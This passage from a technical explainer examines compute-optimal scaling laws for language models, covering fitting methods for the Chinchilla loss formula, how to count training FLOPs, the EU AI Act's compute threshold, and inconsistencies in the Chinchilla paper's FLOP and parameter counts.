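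Raising the sum to a power does not move its minimum, so the algebra for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens stays the same. But the fitted values of A, B, α and β change, which changes the optimal number of tokens per parameter. When extrapolated to the compute of the largest current models, the formulas with and without the power give ratios that differ by a factor of 100.

### More flexible fits and near ties

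A formula with five constants may be too rigid for the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) compared it with a small neural network and kernel regression, two standard regression methods that assume no particular formula. They fitted each method to a random 80 percent of the 240 recovered Chinchilla runs and measured its error on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. The flexible methods' average squared error was almost half the formula's.

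Fitting a separate curve for each model size worked even better. The mean squared error was 7.8 × 10^-5, against 4.8 × 10^-4 for the formula, or typical errors of 0.009 and 0.022 nats. An error of 0.009 nats is about as small as the precision of the plot's colours allows. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement comes from having many more constants to adjust. Still, the data exponent varied between about 0.3 and 0.6 across model sizes, while the Chinchilla formula uses a single β for all of them.

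Using the neural network instead of the Chinchilla formula barely changed the recommended split between model size and training tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues used the network to predict the loss on a fine grid of model sizes and token counts, then picked the lowest loss at each compute budget. This gave a = 0.482 and b = 0.504, compared with a = 0.513 and b = 0.487 from the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs.

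Predictions of the loss itself are much less stable, even if the formula is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how many different sets of constants match the same data about equally well. The usual search from a grid of starting values cannot guarantee finding the best fit.

Their method does provide a guarantee. They rewrite the formula so that raising any of its five constants can only raise the predicted losses. For any box of possible constants, the predictions at its lowest and highest corners then bound every prediction inside it. If even the best fit these bounds allow is worse than one already found, they discard the box. Otherwise they split it in two and repeat.

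On four datasets, including the recovered Chinchilla runs and Meta's Llama 3 runs, the usual search for the constants ended with a fitting error between 2 and 180 percent above the true minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as the search's, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training compute in each dataset, at 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these sets of constants by a factor of 14 on one dataset and 146 on another.

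These factors are large partly because the loss falls very slowly with compute, which turns a small disagreement about the floor E into a big disagreement about FLOPs. They also describe models at a fixed ratio, so they have no direct bearing on which ratio is best.

### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Approach 2 is appealing largely because it avoids the five-constant search. Its weakness is that it fits parabolas to IsoFLOP curves, which are not true parabolas. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, by researchers at the Open Athena AI Foundation and the University of Michigan, examines the consequences.

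Suppose the Chinchilla formula is exactly right. Let w be the natural logarithm of N divided by the best N for a budget, and let P and Q be the size penalty and the data penalty at that best point. With compute fixed, a model e^w times larger gets e^w times fewer tokens, so

loss(w) = E + P × e^(−αw) + Q × e^(βw)

At the minimum, αP = βQ. Expanding the exponentials around w = 0 and using that condition gives

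loss(w) ≈ E + P + Q + ½(α²P + β²Q)w² + (αP/6)(β² − α²)w³ + …

The w² term is a parabola, and the w³ term makes the curve lopsided unless α equals β. Chinchilla's published α is larger than its β, so the loss rises faster towards small models. A parabola is symmetric, so the best-fitting one has its lowest point too far towards large models. The fit therefore overestimates the optimal number of parameters and underestimates the optimal number of tokens. Fitting over a wider range of model sizes includes more of the lopsided part of the curve and shifts the lowest point further.

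At the minimum, αP = βQ, so the ratio of P to Q is the same at every budget. Every IsoFLOP curve therefore has the same shape, and every fitted minimum is off by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the line through the minima without changing its slope, so the exponents are right but the intercept is wrong.

The researchers confirmed this with noise-free losses calculated from the published Chinchilla loss surface. The intercept was off by 0.3 percent when model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1 percent when they ranged from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. The intercept is a logarithm, and over the wider range the predicted token count was 5.1 percent too low. On an invented surface with one exponent three times the other, the same wider range gave an error of 23 percent.

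These errors are small for Chinchilla. A larger one comes from choosing model sizes before the best size is known, which may leave them clustered on one side of the minimum. In simulations whose runs were centred on three times the best token count, the fitted token count was too high, and the error was largest when the range was narrow. Narrowing the range therefore fixes the first errors but makes this one worse. If the runs are further off-centre at each successive compute budget, the fitted exponents are wrong too. The published IsoFLOP curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models all show signs of off-centre runs.

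The test on Llama 3 shows how large such errors can be. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. The researchers read the individual runs off Meta's published plot, and their parabolas reproduced Meta's own exponent for tokens, 0.537. Extrapolated to the full budget, the parabolas gave about 60 percent more tokens than a surface fitted to the same runs. Because the budget is fixed, the model would also be too small by a factor of about 1.6, making the ratio of tokens to parameters about 2.6 times too high.

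According to the fitted surface, a well-chosen split would have reached the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute, saving about $1.4 million (90 percent interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). After the researchers removed the badly centred runs and the budgets with almost no visible curve, the two methods agreed closely. The same comparison on the Chinchilla data, extrapolated to Chinchilla's own budget, gave a waste of 37.9 percent before these removals and 12.5 percent after them. In each case the benchmark is another fitted surface, since nobody has trained these large models at the alternative split.

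The proposed remedy, VPNLS, goes back to fitting the surface but makes the search easier. For any chosen α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three exactly and the optimiser only has to search over the two exponents. In the five-constant search, the error is about 3.5 × 10^11 times more sensitive in the steepest direction than in the flattest, and an imbalance that large is a common reason for optimisers to stop early. In the two-exponent search, the factor is about 11.

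The main test used 9,216 simulated experiments for each method, with noisy losses, very unequal exponents and misplaced runs. The largest errors in a were:

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas (Approach 2) | 716 percent |
| Five-constant fit from one random start | 296 percent |
| Approach 3 as Hoffmann and colleagues specified it | 44 percent |
| VPNLS | 34 percent |

Approach 3 does nearly as well as the new method when the optimiser runs to the end. The simulated noise was also high, at 0.05 to 0.2 nats, compared with about 0.01 to 0.05 in real IsoFLOP experiments. A milder test used realistic noise, equal exponents and perfectly centred runs. These conditions suit the parabola fits, but their estimates still had about eight times the variance of those from the other two methods. Both tests used losses generated from the Chinchilla formula, so they don't show how the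 methods perform where the formula is wrong.

### How the choice of runs changes the exponent

All of these studies take a set of runs as given. In 2025, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, varied the set itself. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, from 3 to 80 layers deep, on 350 billion tokens each. Where Hoffmann and colleagues had kept the proportions of their models similar, these ranged from very wide and shallow to narrow and deep. McLeish and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 2 billion tokens, then fitted scaling laws to different subsets of the results, using a modified Approach 1 and the standard Approach 3. These are the values of a:

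| Runs in the fit | Approach 1 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All saved copies | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Training repeated with half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Approach 1's estimate changes by as much as 0.34 depending on the data used. Approach 3's estimate is steadier but stays well above one half, so the two methods disagree by 0.24 on the same runs. Part of this probably comes from the models' unusual shapes and small size.

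A second experiment is harder to dismiss because it uses Chinchilla's own data. McLeish and colleagues refitted the surface to only five Chinchilla model sizes, each with a close counterpart among their own models. The exponent rose from 0.513 to 0.612. A published guide to scaling laws recommends five models as enough. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the best model becomes 11 times larger with the first exponent and 17 times larger with the second.

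### The exponent and the ratio

The table compares the fits to the full Chinchilla data at Gopher's compute budget, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs. The last two rows are calculated from the refitted constants using the 6ND rule.

| Fit | a | Best model | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 | 67 billion parameters | 22 |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 63 billion | 22 |
| Approach 3 as published | 0.46 | 40 billion | 60 |
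| Approach 3, refit to 240 runs | 0.51 | 72 billion | 18 |
| Approach 3, refit to all 245 runs | 0.57 | 120 billion | 6 |

Estimates of the exponent a range from 0.46 to 0.57, while estimates of the ratio of tokens to parameters range from 6 to 60. An error that is the same at every budget, such as the shifted parabola, changes the ratio but not the exponent. Any error in the exponent also affects the ratio, which scales with compute as C^(1−2a). Over five factors of ten in compute, an error of 0.02 in a, one standard error in the refit, changes the ratio by a factor of 1.6. Besiroglu and colleagues accordingly find that their surface is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs. The ratio of about 20 that Schaeffer and colleagues found also has wide intervals, whichever of three parameter counts they used.

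Other companies' experiments support an exponent near one half for ordinary transformers trained on web text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* lists published values of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 from DeepSeek on three datasets, and 0.46 from the open OLMo models. Meta's Llama 3 exponent for tokens implies 0.46. All are well below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. The main exceptions to this pattern are the surface fits to the Gemstones models. The evidence that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for 20 tokens per parameter.

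A wrong ratio of tokens to parameters does little harm, however, because the loss changes little around the optimum. On the loss surface refitted to 240 runs, training with Gopher's compute budget at either 6 or 60 tokens per parameter raises the loss by less than 0.004 nats over the best split, which is equivalent to losing 11 or 12 percent of the compute.

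## How is each FLOP of a training step counted?

Every estimate of the best split depends on a figure for training compute, and most researchers take that figure from the 6ND rule instead of counting operations. An exact count is not much harder, because almost all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. It requires only the formula for the FLOPs in a matrix product and the four sizes d, L, S and V.

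### What one matrix costs

The forward pass multiplies a token's vector x of d numbers by a weight matrix W with d rows and m columns, giving y = xW. Each of the m numbers in y is a sum of d products, which takes d multiplications and d − 1 additions, or about 2d FLOPs. Computing all of y takes about 2dm FLOPs. W has dm weights, so the forward pass uses about two FLOPs per weight for each token.

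The backward pass starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Each of its m numbers is the rate at which the loss changes with one number in y. The training program computes two things from g.

| Step | Computation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | y = xW | 2dm |
| Backward pass, gradient for the weights | xᵀg, added to the total for the batch | 2dm |
| Backward pass, gradient for the input | gWᵀ | 2dm |

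The optimiser uses the gradient for the weights to update W. This gradient consists of dm products, one for each pair of a number in x and a number in g, and the program adds each product to the sum from the other tokens. The gradient for the input goes to the layer below, which uses it in its own backward pass. Computing each gradient takes as many FLOPs as the forward product, so the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. The two passes together take 6dm FLOPs, or six per weight per token. How To Scale Your Model gives the same derivation for a whole batch.

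Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves every FLOP count here. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting, this is the most common reason papers disagree by a factor of two. Chip makers count the pair as two operations when they state a processor's speed.

The optimiser adds a negligible number of FLOPs. It updates each weight once per training step, using perhaps a dozen operations. In the head-to-head runs by Hoffmann and colleagues, each step covered half a million tokens, so the forward and backward passes used three million FLOPs per weight.

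### The three main terms

At six FLOPs per weight, the 12d² weights in each block cost 72d² per token, and L blocks cost 72Ld².

Attention adds a further term. A token's query has d numbers in total across the attention heads. Multiplying the query with S keys takes 2Sd FLOPs, and the weighted sum over S values takes another 2Sd. These products involve no weights, but training still takes three times the FLOPs of the forward pass. Both factors in each product come from earlier computation, so the backward pass must compute a gradient for each, which takes two products for every forward one. Each block therefore takes 4Sd FLOPs per token forward and 8Sd backward, for a total of 12LSd over all L blocks.

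The output head has Vd weights and costs 6Vd. The total per training token is

72Ld² + 12LSd + 6Vd = 72Ld² × (1 + S/(6d) + V/(12Ld))

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), by researchers at Nvidia, gives this formula in its appendix, multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch. The fractions in the brackets are the attention term and the cost of the output head, each divided by the cost of the blocks. Multiplying this formula by D gives the training compute.

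The other operations add few FLOPs. The softmax, which turns attention scores into fractions, takes about three FLOPs per score in the count by Hoffmann and colleagues, and each head has S scores per token. The formula in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of open models, also includes the normalisation layers, at 7 FLOPs per number processed, and the non-linear function in the feed-forward part, at 20. For GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model OpenAI released in 2019, these additions come to about 4 million FLOPs per token, less than half a percent of the total.

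### GPT-2 small and Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has d = 768, L = 12, S = 1,024 and V = 50,257. Its blocks use 72 × 12 × 768² = 510 million FLOPs per token. Chinchilla has d = 8,192, L = 80, S = 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 32,000.

| Term | GPT-2 small | Share | Chinchilla | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 72Ld² | 510 million | 59.6% | 386.5 billion | 95.6% |
| Attention term, 12LSd | 113 million | 13.3% | 16.1 billion | 4.0% |
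| Output head, 6Vd | 232 million | 27.1% | 1.6 billion | 0.4% |
| Total per token | 854 million | | 404.2 billion | |

The output head is a single matrix, but in GPT-2 small it uses almost half as many FLOPs as all twelve blocks together. In Chinchilla, it accounts for a very small share of the FLOPs.

Chinchilla's total over 1.4 trillion tokens is 5.66 × 10^23 FLOPs. The 6ND rule gives a higher total, 5.88 × 10^23, even though it omits the attention term. This is because the rule uses DeepMind's published size of 70 billion parameters, while the matrices in the formula hold 64.7 billion weights. The difference of 5.3 billion weights is about the size of one additional d-by-d matrix in every block.

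Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, work out how quickly the smaller terms fade. They kept the ratio of width to layers the same at every model size. The parameters in the blocks then grow as the cube of the width, and the forward pass costs

2N × (1 + k₁S/N^(1/3) + k₂V/N^(2/3))

where N is the non-embedding parameter count and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend only on the model's proportions. With ten times the parameters, the share of the attention term falls to 46 percent of its earlier value and that of the output head to 22 percent, as long as context and vocabulary stay the same. The formula gives the FLOPs directly from N, so Busbridge and colleagues could measure size in non-embedding parameters and still count nearly all the compute. They recommend that other researchers also keep a fixed ratio of width to layers.

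*The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reuses this formula for models that fill in hidden pieces of text, images and sound. Non-embedding parameters make up as little as a fifth of these models' total. Six FLOPs per non-embedding parameter was therefore far too low for the small models, and the researchers had to search numerically for the best split between N and D. The factor of six held for the larger models.

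### Where the 6ND rule comes from

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the forward pass takes 2N + 2LSd FLOPs per token, where N = 12Ld² is the number of non-embedding parameters. They dropped the 2LSd term because d was much larger than S/12 in most of their models. They counted the backward pass as twice the forward pass, which gave a total of 6N FLOPs per token. Their table of operations lists 2Vd for the output head, but their total leaves it out, so they called the result "non-embedding compute".

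A width d greater than S/12 is not enough to make attention's share of the FLOPs negligible. At d = S/12, the attention term in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is as large as the rest of the blocks, so the width must be many times greater. The paper used a context of 1,024 tokens, so S/12 is about 85, and one of its smallest models had two layers and a width of 128. By the paper's own count, attention adds 67 percent to the FLOPs of this model's blocks. By the full count, attention adds 133 percent and the output head uses sixteen times as many FLOPs as the blocks, so the 6N estimate covers only about 5 percent of the model's total.

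Later users kept the six but changed the N. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of models whose units communicate in pulses, distinguishes three versions of N, and they matter there because the two vocabulary matrices hold between 15 and 67 percent of all parameters. The same three versions for GPT-2 small, if its embedding table and output head were separate matrices, give these results:

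| N includes | N | 6N per token | Compared with the full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks only | 84.9 million | 510 million | 40% too low |
| Blocks and output head | 123.5 million | 741 million | 13% too low |
| Blocks, output head and embedding table | 162.1 million | 973 million | 14% too high |

With the middle version, 6N equals 72Ld² + 6Vd exactly, and only the attention term is missing. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), accordingly name attention as the only non-negligible error in 6ND, and they find that it causes a large and systematic undercount for smaller models. The last version leaves out the attention term and counts a matrix product that never takes place, so it is closer than the first only by accident.

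### Embedding lookups and shared matrices

Copying a token's row from the embedding table takes no multiplications, and the backward pass only adds d numbers to that row's gradient. Kaplan and colleagues count 4d FLOPs per token for the embedding and Busbridge and colleagues count 2d, both of which are tiny.

The lookup can also be written as a matrix product, in which a vector with a single 1 and V − 1 zeros multiplies the table. Hoffmann and colleagues count this product in full, at 2Vd in the forward pass and 6Vd in training. Later sources repeat this count. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes it in a table of operations credited to Kaplan and colleagues, whose own figure is about 25,000 times smaller for GPT-2's vocabulary. The Python code in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) also includes it, although the researchers published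 the code as a more thorough replacement for 6ND. *How To Scale Your Model* derives 6Vd for the output head, but its chapter summary gives 12Vd for the vocabulary, which amounts to counting the lookup as a second product. The formula in *Cerebras-GPT* also counts the product but subtracts the operations for the input's gradient, which a lookup doesn't need.

GPT-2 uses one matrix as both embedding table and output head. Sharing the matrix saves Vd parameters (38.6 million in GPT-2 small) but no FLOPs, because the model still multiplies its final vector by the whole matrix to score every token in the vocabulary.

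### The causal mask

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of keys per query rises from 1 to S across a context and averages about S/2. Code that computes all S × S scores and then blanks out those for later tokens (causal masking) does about twice the necessary work. Skipping those scores reduces the attention term from 12LSd to 6LSd.

Most formulas count the full attention matrix. Busbridge and colleagues count half of it because they consider this closer to current best practice, and they read Kaplan and colleagues' 2LSd for the forward pass the same way. Kaplan and colleagues don't explain the figure, which would also result from counting the key-query products in full and forgetting the weighted sums.

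Halving the attention FLOPs changes the total by 7 percent for GPT-2 small and 2 percent for Chinchilla. Halving is correct only for models in which each token attends only to earlier tokens. Masked diffusion models use the text on both sides of a gap, so the formula that *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* takes from Busbridge and colleagues probably undercounts their attention.

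### Recomputation

The backward pass needs the vectors from the forward pass, such as x in the product xᵀg. How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing them all takes 84 terabytes of memory for a 64-layer model of width 8,192 with four million tokens in a batch. Training programs therefore often discard some of these vectors and recompute them during the backward pass.

If a program recomputes every block, it runs one more forward pass through the blocks. Each weight in them then costs eight FLOPs instead of six, and the attention term rises from 12LSd to 16LSd. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), count this way and get

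96Ld² × (1 + S/(6d) + V/(16Ld))

The output head stays at 6Vd because the program does not recompute it. A different design can also bring the blocks to 96Ld². If the feed-forward parts have three matrices and expand to 4d, the blocks have 16Ld² weights, including 4Ld² for attention, and each weight takes six FLOPs. Busbridge and colleagues used three matrices but expanded only to 8d/3, which brings the count for the blocks back to 72Ld².

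Another option, which takes less computation, is to recompute only the key-query products and the weighted sums, whose results take up a lot of memory but need few FLOPs to compute. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports that this cut the memory for stored vectors by 70 percent for a model of GPT-3's size. In a test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation made the forward and backward passes 39 percent slower, and the selective method made them 7 percent slower. For models of 530 billion and one trillion parameters, the slowdowns were 36 percent with full recomputation and 2 percent with the selective method.

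The paper gives the extra FLOPs of the selective method as 2.7 percent for GPT-3, which corresponds to another 12LSd. This appears to be a mistake, because the operations it lists are one additional forward pass of the two attention products, which is 4LSd, or 0.9 percent.

Because of recomputation, engineers distinguish model FLOPs, the work of one forward and one backward pass, from hardware FLOPs, the work the processors actually do. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) converts published speeds for Megatron models, Nvidia's large transformers, from hardware FLOPs to model FLOPs. A model with 18.4 billion parameters ran at 135 trillion FLOPs per second on each processor, 43 percent of the maximum of 312 trillion, assuming eight FLOPs per parameter per token. With the formula 6N + 12LSd, the same run reached 34 percent of the maximum. The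 formula comes from Appendix B of Google's paper on PaLM, which made this kind of utilisation figure popular.

### Six conventions side by side

The last convention in the table comes from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's codebase for training small chat models. Its *GPT model* documentation page describes a function that counts six FLOPs per weight, excludes all lookup tables and adds 12Sd per layer for attention. By default, three out of four layers attend to only half the context, and the function uses the shorter length for them. The model also looks up additional vectors for each token at every other layer. Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, puts these tables at about 55 percent of all parameters, so counting six FLOPs for every parameter would more than double the true total.

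The table gives training FLOPs per token for the standard block with 12d² weights, excluding the softmax. The last column gives the values for GPT-2 small under each convention.

| Convention | Embedding lookup | Blocks | Attention term | Output head | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 6N | left out | 72Ld² | left out | left out | 510 million |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 6Vd | 72Ld² | 12LSd | 6Vd | 1,086 million |
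| Narayanan and colleagues | none | 96Ld² | 16LSd | 6Vd | 1,062 million |
| PaLM, Appendix B | none if shared with the head | 72Ld² | 12LSd | 6Vd | 854 million |
| Busbridge and colleagues | 6d | 72Ld² | 6LSd | 6Vd | 798 million |
| nanochat, default windows | none | 72Ld² | 12LSd, with shorter S in most layers | 6Vd | 812 million |

The highest count for GPT-2 small is more than twice the lowest, and a more detailed formula does not guarantee a better count. The itemised formula by Hoffmann and colleagues gives a count 27 percent above the 854 million FLOPs per token derived here, because it includes the embedding lookup, while six times GPT-2 small's 123.5 million parameters is only 13 percent below. The choice of formula matters much less for Chinchilla's dimensions. Without recomputation, the counts range from 386 billion to 406 billion FLOPs per token, a difference of 5 percent. Narayanan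 and colleagues' count, which includes recomputation, is 538 billion.

### The European Union's method

FLOP counts also matter legally, because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lets developers choose any estimation method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report and document their assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, and developers need not count the FLOPs spent recomputing activations to save memory. The legal quantity is therefore closer to model FLOPs than to hardware FLOPs.

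The annex describes two methods. One multiplies the number of processors by the training time, each processor's peak speed and the average share of that speed reached. The other counts operations from the model's design, and for large dense transformers the Commission accepts 6ND, where N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission applied the methods to eight models with roughly one billion parameters and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs. For example, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

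In its examples of the hardware method, the Commission assumes that processors reach half their peak speed. The Megatron run with 18.4 billion parameters reached 34 percent of peak, counted in model FLOPs. Assuming 50 percent for that run would overestimate its model FLOPs by 32 percent of the reported figure, just outside the margin.

The 6ND method stays within the margin for GPT-2 small, where the full count is 15 percent above the estimate, but it fails when the context is long compared with the width. The attention term, counted in full, reaches 30 percent of the cost of the blocks at S = 1.8d, which is about 1,800 tokens for a model of width 1,024 and 14,700 for one as wide as Chinchilla. These limits double if the code skips the masked half of the attention matrix.

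A footnote in the guidelines is supposed to exclude such cases, but it misstates the condition from Kaplan and colleagues. They compared the context length with the model's width, but the footnote treats a model as large enough for 6ND if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the context length. Even for a context of 128,000 tokens, one twelfth is fewer than 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that, so the footnote excludes none of them.

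## Which FLOPs and parameters did the Chinchilla paper itself count?

In Appendix F of the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues write that they included all training FLOPs, even those of the embedding matrices. The same appendix has a table comparing their count with the 6ND rule for six models. But the numbers in that table match a count of the transformer blocks alone, without the embedding table or the output head.

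### Appendix F and its table

Per training token, the operations listed in the appendix add up to

L × (72d² + 12Sd + 9HS) + 6Vd + 6Vd

where H is the number of attention heads and 9HS is the cost of the softmax. One 6Vd is the output head, and the other is the embedding lookup, counted as a full matrix product.

Hoffmann and colleagues divided their FLOP count by 6ND and found the differences between the two "very small". The table below compares their ratios with those from three versions of the formula, calculated with a context of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000.

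| Model | Published ratio | Blocks only | Blocks and output head | Blocks, output head and embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million parameters | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.58 |
| 305 million | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 552 million | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 1.1 billion | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 6.8 billion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

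Counting only the blocks reproduces all six published ratios to two decimals. The formula as written, shown in the last column, doesn't match any of them. For the smallest model, it gives a difference of 58 percent, while the published difference is 3 percent. The published ratios rise from the first model to the second and then fall, whereas the ratios from both versions that include the output head fall steadily.

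For the 73-million-parameter model, the ratio is close to one because the two counts' omissions nearly cancel. The 6ND rule leaves out the attention term, worth 36 percent of 6N, while the block count leaves out the output head, worth 28 percent, and an extra matrix in each block, worth 6 percent in total. As models grow, the attention term and the head shrink relative to 6N but the extra matrices do not, so the ratio drops below one and would approach 0.92 for very wide models.

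### The correction that Karpathy reported

Karpathy (2022) ran into the same mismatch in a notebook for nanoGPT, a small codebase for training models of GPT-2's size. The notebook's FLOP function has the formula from Appendix F commented out and adds up only the attention and feed-forward parts. Karpathy explains in the code that, according to correspondence with an author, "apparently there is typo in the paper", and that the table leaves out the embeddings and the final scores. With that change, the notebook's ratios agree with the table.

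This is Karpathy's account of a private exchange, and he does not name the author in the notebook. Hoffmann and colleagues kept both the sentence and the formula in the version they published at NeurIPS in late 2022, at about the same time as the notebook. The arithmetic is enough, without the correspondence, to show that they used the reduced count for the table, but it can't show whether they also used it for the compute of the 400 training runs. They probably did, because their main text refers to Appendix F for all FLOP counts.

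Nobody outside DeepMind can check this against the training runs, because the company never released the raw data, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. The 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered can't be used to check it either, because the number of training tokens in each run has to be calculated from its compute, and that already requires a way of counting FLOPs.

### What the missing output head could change

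The correct count includes 6Vd per token once, for the output head. Hoffmann and colleagues' compute figures are too low by 6Vd per token if the table reflects what they did, and too high by the same amount if the text does, because they would then have counted a second product for the embedding.

The output head's share of the FLOPs shrinks quickly as models grow. The head adds 27 percent to the FLOPs of the transformer blocks in the 73-million-parameter model, 8 percent at 509 million parameters, 5 percent at 1.1 billion, 2 percent at 6.8 billion and 1 percent at 16 billion. Of the 50 model shapes that Hoffmann and colleagues list, 34 have more than 500 million parameters.

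The fitted loss surface gives an estimate of the effect on the exponents. Let ε be the percentage by which the cost of a training token rises when the model has one percent more parameters. The condition for the best split then becomes

α × A/N^α = ε × β × B/D^β

and the 6ND rule is the special case in which ε is one. Adding the head to the count has two opposite effects. Every token costs more, so a given budget pays for fewer tokens, which favours a smaller model. But the head's share falls as the model grows, so ε is lower and extra parameters are a little cheaper than the blocks alone suggest, which favours a larger one.

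Approach 2 had nine compute budgets, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives best model sizes for them from about 220 million to 5 billion parameters. At the lower end, the head adds 12 percent to the FLOPs of the blocks. With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the first effect lowers the best size there by 6 percent and the second raises it by 10 percent, a net increase of about 4 percent. At the upper end, the head adds 2 percent and the net increase is less than 1 percent. Because the increase is larger for small models, the correction lowers the exponent a by about 0.005. The published interval for Approach 2, 0.462 to 0.534, is much wider than that.

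Approach 3 is less affected by errors in counting FLOPs, because compute enters only after the fit, through the 6ND rule. The published N includes one vocabulary matrix, so the rule counts the output head. Its errors are omitting the attention term and including an extra matrix in each block.

### Two figures for Gopher's compute

The end of Appendix F has another discrepancy, in Gopher's training budget. The figure of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs comes from DeepMind's earlier paper on that model, but Hoffmann and colleagues write that their own, slightly more accurate calculation gives 6.3 × 10^23.

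The formula in the appendix does not give that number either. Gopher has 80 layers and a width of 16,384, and it trained on 300 billion tokens with a context of 2,048. Under the formula, its blocks take 4.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, and the vocabulary terms add less than half a percent. Full recomputation of the blocks would bring the total to 6.3 × 10^23, which may be where the figure comes from, although the appendix does not mention recomputation.

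A compute budget is comparable with the small runs only if both count FLOPs the same way. Under Approach 1, the best model size grows with the square root of compute, giving 61 billion parameters at 4.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, 67 billion at 5.76 × 10^23 and 70 billion at 6.3 × 10^23. The choice of FLOP figure for Gopher therefore changes the recommended size more than the missing output head does, but less than switching between the published versions of Approaches 1 and 3. The ratio stays at about 22 tokens per parameter in all three cases because model size and training data change in proportion.

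### Three readings of the parameter counts

Hoffmann and colleagues list the width, layers, attention heads and parameter count of every model, so anyone can recompute the parameter count from the other figures. Schaeffer and colleagues did so using the standard formula of 12d² weights per block plus one vocabulary matrix, and got fewer parameters than the published count for all 50 models. When they counted five attention matrices per block instead of four, their results agreed with the published counts for 44 of the 50.

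Schaeffer and colleagues present the fifth matrix as a best fit and do not explain it. It is probably the extra matrix for relative positions that Karpathy includes for the Chinchilla models in his notebook. GPT-2 encodes a token's position by adding a position vector to the token's embedding. A model with relative positions instead adjusts each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens, and uses the extra matrix to turn those distances into keys. Such a matrix in every block would also account for the 5.3 billion parameters missing from the standard count for Chinchilla itself.

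The six remaining mismatches come from copying errors in Schaeffer and colleagues' reprint of the list of model shapes. Their copy differs from the original only in these six rows, five in the number of layers and one in the number of attention heads and the parameter count. With the original values, the formula with five matrices reproduces all 50 counts to within two million parameters.

The copying errors also inflate the paper's headline number, a gap of up to 15.2 percent between the readings. The 15.2 percent figure comes from a model with 1.27 billion parameters, which has 22 layers in the original list and 20 in the copy. Without the errors, the standard formula gives counts 5 to 8 percent below the published ones.

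When Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss surface with each of the three readings, none of the five constants changed significantly. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was about 20 in every case and fell slightly as compute grew. For each tenfold increase in compute, it fell by 1.2 with the published counts, 1.0 with five matrices and 0.6 with the standard formula, but the intervals are too wide to say which trend is right. The copying errors made the readings differ more than they should, so the test was somewhat stricter than necessary and the finding of no significant change still holds.

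### How wrong could the parameter counts be?

In the second half of their study, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the standard formula's parameter counts in four ways and refitted the surface each time.

Multiplying every count by the same factor barely changes the exponents. If each N is c times too large, multiplying A by c^α compensates, and α does not change. The best number of tokens per parameter changes roughly as 1/c but is still the same at every budget. Schaeffer and colleagues tried factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and the fit broke down only at the two smallest. The fifth attention matrix is close to this case because it makes up a similar share of every model. Leaving it out should lower A by 2 or 3 percent, well within the 26 percent standard error of A in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

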